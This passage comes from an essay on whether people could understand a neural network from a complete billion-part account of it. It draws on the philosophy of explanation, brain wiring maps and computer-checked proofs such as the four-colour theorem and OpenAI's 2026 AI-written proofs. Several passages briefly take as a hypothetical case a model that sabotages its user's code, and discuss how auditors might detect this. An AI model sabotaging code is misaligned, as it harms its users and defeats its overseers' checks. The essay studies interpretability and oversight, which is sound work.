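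The study shows that full access to a chip's parts is not enough to understand it. People designed the chip and engineers understand it well, so the study doesn't show that it is beyond understanding. A trained network may not have an orderly hierarchy like the chip's. But interpretability researchers can intervene more precisely than Jonas and Kording did, and the billion-part account already describes what each part does. With a similar description of every transistor, an engineer could probably identify the adders.

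Brain wiring diagrams are a similar case. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, the worm that section 9 mentioned as mapped but still not understood. In 2024, researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections.

These diagrams don't fully record how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change a neuron's behaviour. An artificial network's weights specify all of its connections exactly, so the failure to understand the worm is weaker evidence about such networks than it would be if the worm's diagram were as complete. The diagrams are also useful as references. Researchers have used the fly's diagram to simulate how its brain responds to the taste of sugar and to predict which neurons help start feeding, and experiments in living flies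 confirmed many of the predictions.

De Regt and colleagues describe how neuroscientists try to make such maps intelligible by compressing them. One popular label is "small-world network", which means that a signal can get from any neuron to any other in a few steps although most connections are local. Neuroscientists summarise this property with two numbers, one for how tightly neighbours cluster and one for the typical path length. But different structures can produce the same property, such as dense local clusters with a few long-range links, or modules nested inside larger modules. Scientists therefore have to work out what the label means each time they apply it. Readers would have similar work to do if a billion-part account of an AI model were summarised in two numbers.

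*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses de Regt's theory alongside Daniel Wilkenfeld's, which treats understanding as the compression of information. On Wilkenfeld's view, someone understands the recipe if they have a compact representation from which they could work out the details they need.

### Processes that nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to describe computer simulations. San Pedro quotes both of his definitions in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, can never know all of those elements. A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two sources of opacity. A computation may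 be too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link its inputs to its outputs.

San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, and that the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another. Learning can reduce ordinary opacity, perhaps to nothing. It can also reduce essential opacity, but only down to a limit set by the person's abilities.

Nobody could live long enough to read the billion-part account. If every part is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to any human, and the account reduces its opacity without removing it. But Humphreys's definitions do not specify which elements are relevant. An auditor who cares only about the refusal might need one fact about knives and weapons, and could learn everything relevant within a few hours.

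In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza follows Kästner and Crook in looking for relevant elements above the level of single neurons, such as circuits or patterns of activation. He discusses Kathleen Creel's distinction between structural transparency, which is knowing how a program's parts fit together, and algorithmic transparency, which is knowing the overall rules it follows. Creel doubts that a map of the parts can be enough when they are tiny, simple and numerous, as neurons are. Rabiza replies that circuits and features make better maps than neurons do, but he concedes that taking a network apart function by function doesn't guarantee algorithmic transparency. Creel's objection would also apply to an account with a billion features, because they would be larger than neurons but still far too numerous.

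### Understanding a model and understanding the world through it

Scientists often use a network to study something else, such as disease, and may not care how the network works. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's complexity needn't stop them from learning about the world. The usual obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon being studied.

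Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could segregate neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated.

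People can understand Schelling's model of segregation without knowing where each coin moved or which programming language was used to simulate it. The model by itself showed only how segregation could arise. To explain why any real city was segregated, researchers needed evidence that people there act on preferences about who their neighbors are. Evidence gathered some years later gave the model limited support. Sullivan says this evidence made the model more explanatory, although its inner workings had not changed.

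She applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records. She thinks doctors who want to understand these illnesses should worry less about the network's complexity and more about whether the patterns it uses correspond to real causes.

Critics reply that a trained network is harder to set aside than Schelling's coins, because its users don't know what function it computes and so can't confirm that it computes the right one. Sullivan compares the network to a climate program that computes factorials, whose users needn't know how it does so as long as the result is right. But those users know the rule for factorials, while nobody can write down the rule for recognising a handwritten digit. Checking every possible input isn't feasible either, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about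 10²³⁶ possible versions.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle, because a network trained on real data already has a link to the world. For Jensen, the obstacle is that scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the pattern the network found, which he calls mechanism uncertainty. If Deep Patient linked a blood test to diabetes, doctors would still have to discover why the two are correlated.

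A complete account of Deep Patient would help only indirectly with either problem. Doctors could learn from it which patterns the network relies on, but they would have to study patients to find out whether those patterns reflect causes.

Sullivan's argument therefore doesn't show that people can do without understanding a model when they are worried about the model itself. She separates the two questions and accepts that someone who asks how a model works needs details of how it works. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which is a gap in understanding models. Humphreys's opacity also concerns the computation itself. The theories of de Regt, Khalifa, Strevens and Elgin cover phenomena of any kind, so they apply whether someone wants to explain diabetes or the model's refusal to give the recipe.

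Link uncertainty still has a counterpart in interpretability, because an account of a network is itself a model, and the link is its faithfulness to the network. The imagined account is correct by assumption, but its readers would need evidence of that before they could rely on it. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that people need stronger evidence for the link and more transparency inside the model when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm. By that standard, judging whether a model would sabotage its user's code requires strong evidence and a lot of transparency.

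### Whether there is one correct list of parts

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the idea that a network has one true set of parts. When a feature for San Francisco splits into eleven in a larger dictionary, researchers tend to see a problem because they assume that one dictionary must be closer to the truth. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct. For example, a biological neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism and also the product of a lower-level mechanism, in which channels in the cell open and close.

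Philosophers of science would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene, and they expect different divisions to suit different purposes. Engineers already choose explanations to suit their purposes. According to de Regt and colleagues, accident investigators who want to improve safety do best with models that include many interacting influences, while those who want to assign blame prefer a single chain of causes.

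This helps human readers because a coarser account with a few thousand parts could be as legitimate as the one with a billion. But an auditor doesn't know in advance which way of dividing the model into parts would reveal a problem.

Some mechanistic philosophers would resist leaving anything out. Rabiza describes Carl Craver's demand that a fully adequate mechanistic explanation include every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps. The billion-part account might come close to meeting this demand, whereas Strevens would want to cut nearly all of it. They can both be right if Craver is describing what the account should contain and Strevens is describing what a person should take from it to answer one question.

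Williams and colleagues also distinguish a vehicle, the internal activity that carries a piece of information, from its content, what that activity represents. An entry could describe exactly when a part is active and what it affects without establishing what the part represents. If a part responds to "carving knife", "dagger" and "sword", it might represent blades, weapons or danger. A reader would expect different reactions to a butter knife, a gun and a cliff depending on which it represents. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what determines the content of brain activity.

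Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In one sense people know all three for a language model, because they know its training objective, its matrix multiplications and its chips, but they can't predict its behaviour from them (see section 1). Marr's procedural level seems to require a description between the matrix multiplications and the behaviour, and the billion-part account would be one attempt to provide it.

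Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is less hopeful that people could use the result. In mature sciences, researchers can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the molecule. With a neural network, they often don't know whether to look for the source of a behaviour in the neurons, the interactions between layers, the training process or the data. Nguyen thinks a network's computations may have no short or humanly comprehensible description, and asks whether explanation could then remain a central requirement of good science or the field would need standards that demand less interpretability. Adopting such standards might be sensible, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

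### Groups, and people with machines

A group of 10,000 people could divide the billion entries among themselves, as in section 7. Would the group then understand the model?

De Regt's theory makes this easier to accept, because it is mainly about scientific communities. Physicists already depend on each other in this way. The 2015 paper that combined two experiments' measurements of the mass of the Higgs boson has more than 5,000 authors, and probably none of them could justify every step alone. Most people would still say that physicists understand how they measured it. Software teams work similarly. Sullivan notes that engineers build systems in modules so that each engineer can work on one level without knowing how the other levels work.

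Lawler points out that de Regt doesn't specify how many members of a community must have access to an explanation before the community understands something. One expert might be enough, or perhaps it takes most of the field.

A stronger objection is that understanding involves seeing how things connect. Suppose one specialist knows that a certain part of the model responds to kitchen knives, and another knows that the same part's output raises the chance of a refusal. Together they have the explanation of the refused recipe, but neither can give it until they talk, so it seems wrong to say that the group understood the refusal before then.

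If 10,000 people divided a billion parts at random, only about one connection in 10,000 would join two parts that the same person had studied. Dividing the parts by topic would work much better if the network were modular, because most connections would then fall within one person's region. A specialist could also rely on a short description of each neighbouring region, as a programmer uses a multiplication routine without reading its code. But Humphreys thought that most simulations are so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans" could in practice understand the process, even though people wrote the code that simulations run on.

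A machine could make the connections between regions. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it as others rely on their brains. By the same reasoning, someone who constantly used a program to search and combine the entries might form a single system with it. That system could explain the refusal, predict the next one and suggest how to prevent it. Anyone who denies that this is understanding needs to explain what is missing.

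The usual reply, as with Deutsch's computers in section 2, is that the program may be producing the answers without any help from the person. If someone else could take the person's place at the keyboard without making the answers any worse, whatever understanding the pair has belongs to the program. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) imagines a system whose predictions are always correct, and argues that scientists would value it enormously but wouldn't be satisfied, because they would want to understand the phenomena themselves.

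In practice, people will fall somewhere in between. Suppose someone asks the program whether the model would have refused the recipe if the recipe had called for a spoon. A person who expects a "no", and would investigate a "yes", has some understanding of their own and could catch some of the program's mistakes. A person with no expectation can only trust the answer, as mathematicians do when they accept a theorem because a computer has checked a proof that none of them can read.

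## Mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians first argued seriously about whether to accept such a proof in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries never share a colour. Most people can understand the theorem in a minute, but nobody has read every step of the proof.

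### How Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem

Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces Appel and Haken's strategy to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and the one with the fewest countries includes a country with only three neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for the rest. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for the missing country, so the original map didn't need five. Mathematicians call a country or group of countries reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, sometimes after swapping colours.

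Completing the proof requires a list of reducible groups such that every map contains at least one of them. Kempe thought single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours were enough. His argument for five neighbours was wrong. The proof was short enough for any mathematician to read, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the error.

Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, later developed a way to show that every map must contain something on a given list. He gave each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. If exactly three countries meet at every corner of the map, the charges always add up to 12:

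Σ (6 − *k*) = 12

However someone moves the charges around, at least one country must end up with a positive charge.

Wilson uses this to show that if every country has at least five neighbours, some country with exactly five must touch one with five or six. Suppose this were false. Each country with five neighbours starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of it to each neighbour. Those neighbours all have at least seven neighbours, so they start at −1 or lower. A country with seven neighbours would become positive only if at least six of them had exactly five neighbours, but then two of those six would touch each other, which the assumption rules out. Countries with more than seven neighbours can't become positive either. No country ends up positive, so the charges can't add up to 12.

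A reader can follow that argument in a few minutes. Appel and Haken's version had 487 rules for moving charge, and they checked about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. A computer then tested whether about 2,000 groups of countries were reducible by considering the ways to colour the ring of countries around each group. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, but a ring of 14, the largest they needed, has 199,291. The final months of work used 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that someone working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder groups. Their first version listed 1,936 groups, and the version published in 1977 listed 1,482.

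The part Appel and Haken did by hand contained many mistakes. Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 in 700 pages of working, most of them misprints, and corrected all but 50 herself. Appel and Haken weren't very worried about the rest, because they could replace any group that turned out not to be reducible. During the search, they had given up on groups that took the computer too long and looked for others.

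When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that summer, the audience applauded politely. Some mathematicians suspected that the printouts contained an error. Others complained that the proof gave them no insight. The mathematician Ian Stewart said that it didn't explain why the theorem is true and that it made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

### Whether an unreadable proof gives mathematical knowledge

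Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read it through and be convinced by it. *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* describes the traditional view that proofs are surveyable and that people know proven results with certainty and by reasoning alone.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem didn't fit this view. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), he listed three features of a proof: it convinces people, they can survey it, and someone could write it in a formal language. Appel and Haken's proof had the other two features, but people couldn't survey it. Mathematicians trusted the computer's result because of evidence about how well computers work, much as astronomers trust a telescope. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew partly from experience, and that mathematics now included something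 like experiments.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a colleague can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. So is a computer proof that uses ordinary methods, although people may reasonably worry that it contains a mistake. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that relying on a computer's calculations is partly empirical, but said the same was already true of calculations people do themselves.

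Swart (1980) thought people could regard all mathematical truths as independent of experience, however they arrived at them. He proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. He also thought that anyone who rejected the four-colour proof for failing to explain the theorem would have to reject every proof that works through a list of cases for the same reason.

In a 1998 reply, Tyler Burge compared relying on a computer to relying on memory. A mathematician working through a long proof may rely on her memory of having proved a step yesterday. She doesn't need to test her memory first, and relying on it doesn't turn her proof into an experiment. Burge argued that people can rely in the same way on a computer that carries out their reasoning, unless they have reason to suspect a fault.

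Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-color theorem partly from experience, but he didn't think this made the theorem doubtful. A computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

Burge's comparison seems reasonable for Appel and Haken, because they knew what their program was doing at each stage. Nobody knows this about a large neural network. If a network produced a purported proof, its past record might be good evidence that the proof was right, but people couldn't treat the network's output as an extension of their own reasoning. They could treat a proof-checking program as such an extension, provided they understood the program.

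Tymoczko also muddled the dispute by using "survey" to mean both taking in a proof at a glance and checking every step. Secco and Pereira suggest borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Bassler, who calls a proof locally surveyable if a person can check all its steps, and globally surveyable if a person can see why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. Nobody can check every step of the four-colour proof, but a few paragraphs can explain why a suitable list of reducible groups would settle the question. A complete list of a network's features might lack both properties.

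### Thurston on what mathematicians want

In his 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston argues that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true or the proof correct. He compares these people to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that a list of answers wasn't what they wanted.

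Thurston's early career shows how a field can have correct proofs and still lose people who understand them. He quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He published the most important ones in a conventional style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians began to leave the field, although many interesting questions remained. By 1993, Thurston thought few people understood the subject as well as its experts once had. He blamed this partly on papers that recorded his conclusions but not the way of thinking behind them.

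When he moved to another subject, he wrote notes that tried to convey his real thoughts and sent them to about 1,200 people. Readers found the notes inspiring, but many told him that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. If a willing human expert has this much trouble explaining a few years of work, a correct machine-written account of a frontier model could easily leave its readers with little understanding.

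*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often forget the context of Thurston's essay. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work on geometrization as an example of speculative mathematics. He never fully published the proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn maintained that the ultimate goal is a proof in the written record. They thought Thurston's analysis might suit other sciences better, because those sciences have much weaker tools for establishing that a result is reliable.

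Thurston thought mathematicians were poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing weak points in an argument, though he didn't want to lower standards of proof. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts soon believed because of its main ideas. They were right that the approach worked, but the proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994.

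### Why people accept what a checker accepts

In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. They were more worried about the part done by hand than the part done by computer. They spent a year writing their own proof, which needed only 633 groups of countries and 32 rules and used a computer for both parts.

This proof was still far too long to check by hand, and any proof of the same kind probably will be too. Edward Moore had constructed a map in which every reducible group is surrounded by a ring of at least 12 countries. Every complete list must therefore include a group with a ring at least that large, which has at least 22,144 colourings. Interpretability researchers have no comparable result about how short an account of a particular network could be. Thomas, who helped produce the new proof, wrote in *An Update on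 the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was "not yet fully understood".

In 2004, Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt about the proof of the four color theorem. He wrote a formal version of Robertson's approach, and a program called Coq checked its roughly 60,000 lines.

A proof checker applies simple rules to each line. For example, if one line states "if *A*, then *B*" and another states *A*, a later line may state *B*. The checker only has to compare symbols and doesn't need any information about maps. A faulty or dishonest proof-writing program can waste people's time with bad proofs, but it can't get a false statement accepted unless the checker or its axioms are faulty, or the computer malfunctions.

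The checker can be short enough for people to read (section 4). People use the same checker for many proofs, so they have many chances to find an error in it. They can also write a second checker to compare with the first.

Readers still have to examine the formal statement and its definitions. Gonthier began by defining "map" and "four-colourable", and a mistake there could have led him to prove a different theorem. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are treated as natural numbers, so a statement containing subtraction may not mean what a mathematician expects.

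In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the usual pyramid of oranges, about 74 per cent. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and several gigabytes of programs and data. After years of work, a panel of 12 referees reported that it was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the calculations. So Hales started a project to write a formal version, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014, mostly using a proof checker called HOL Light.

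The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has an even longer proof. The problem is whether someone can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. At six bytes per word and the reading speed assumed in section 7, a person would need about a million working years to read it.

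Only the negative half of the result needs such a long proof. Listing the colours is enough to show that a valid colouring exists for 7,824, and a short program can check the list. Showing that none exists for 7,825 meant ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, although huge numbers of them could be eliminated together. Safety claims have the same imbalance, since one prompt that leads to sabotage is easy to check, but a proof that no such prompt exists might be enormous.

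### A proof that only a community holds

Mathematicians have also accepted a human-written proof that probably no one person has read in full. The classification of finite simple groups sorts the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 mathematicians.

Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with more than 1,000 further pages. Other specialists have spent decades writing a shorter, better organised version, partly because they fear that nobody will understand the original once its authors have died.

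This resembles the shared understanding of a model discussed in sections 1 and 10. The finished theorem is a list that other mathematicians can use without reading the proof. Thurston thought mathematical knowledge existed mainly in the minds of a community, with documents supporting it. If he was right, people might need to keep training new specialists to preserve their understanding of an AI model, even if the written account never changed.

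### Proofs written by AI

By 2026, AI systems were writing research-level proofs. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten problems set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says such attempts are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct after hearing from experts. But it had been confident about another that turned out to be wrong.

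On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each one solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. This time OpenAI included a Lean proof of every result as well as 249 pages for human readers. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and Quartz (2026) reports that the word appears nowhere in these proofs. For these results, people no longer had to decide how much to trust the model's reasoning, but they still had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems.

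OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all produced by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs.

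The results without Lean proofs should count as claims until experts check them. OpenAI says some could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release but did not endorse the findings.

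A successful check also doesn't show that a result is new or important, or how the model found it. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model to reproduce the results. No proof checker could settle his doubt, because it is about how OpenAI got the proofs.

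Even experts have found the manuscripts hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. One reader's experience of one paper is weak evidence about the rest, but the number of manuscripts is also an obstacle. Thurston thought that specialists could understand a typical paper in their own subfield in a few hours or days. At two days each, one person would need nearly six working years to read 722 manuscripts, even if they specialised in every subject involved.

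Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. After the release, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared a statement from an association that asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the group called the release a display of power rather than scholarship and wanted science to centre on human understanding.

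OpenAI has taken some of this criticism seriously. It plans to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI, and it had people edit the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company also promises clearer explanations in future releases. A Lean proof can save readers from checking every step, which leaves them more time for the ideas, but they have to work those ideas out themselves if the paper doesn't explain them.

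### How far the comparison holds for AI models

When a computer checker accepts a proof of the four-colour theorem, people know what has been proved because they already understood the theorem's statement. The claim that a model is safe has no agreed formal statement (see section 4), so people might not know what a checked proof had ruled out.

A theorem about a particular model also has to specify the model. The four-colour theorem can be stated in one line because it covers all maps. A theorem that no prompt makes a certain network produce a certain output has to specify perhaps a trillion weights, and nobody could read them all to confirm that the network is the one a company has deployed. A program can easily compare the two sets of weights, so this is a much smaller problem than defining sabotage, but people would still need a machine to check which model the theorem is about.

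Appel and Haken could also choose their cases. If they couldn't show that a group of countries was reducible, they used other groups, because many different lists of groups would have proved the theorem. An auditor who can't explain one part of a model has less freedom. Dividing the network differently may help, but the auditor still has to explain what that part does. The auditor can avoid the difficulty only if the developers are willing to change the model.

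The biggest difference is that a proof only has to be valid, whereas people also want an explanation of a model to help them decide what to do. Robertson's proof established the same theorem as Appel and Haken's, so either will do for someone who only wants to know whether four colours are enough. A developer who learns from a valid proof that a model sometimes sabotages code still has to find out what to change. After retraining, the proof no longer applies, because the weights are different. Someone who understood why the original model behaved as it did would have at least some idea what to expect from the retrained one.

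A proof that nobody can read in full can still be useful. Robertson's proof led to a faster method for colouring maps, whose running time grows with the square of the number of countries instead of the fourth power. Wilson estimates that a computer doing a million calculations per second would take one second to colour a map with 1,000 countries, instead of more than 11 days. Mathematicians could design this method without reading all 633 cases because they understood the plan of the proof. An account of an AI model might be useful in the same way if it had a plan that people could follow, but the four-colour theorem gives no reason to expect that it will have one.
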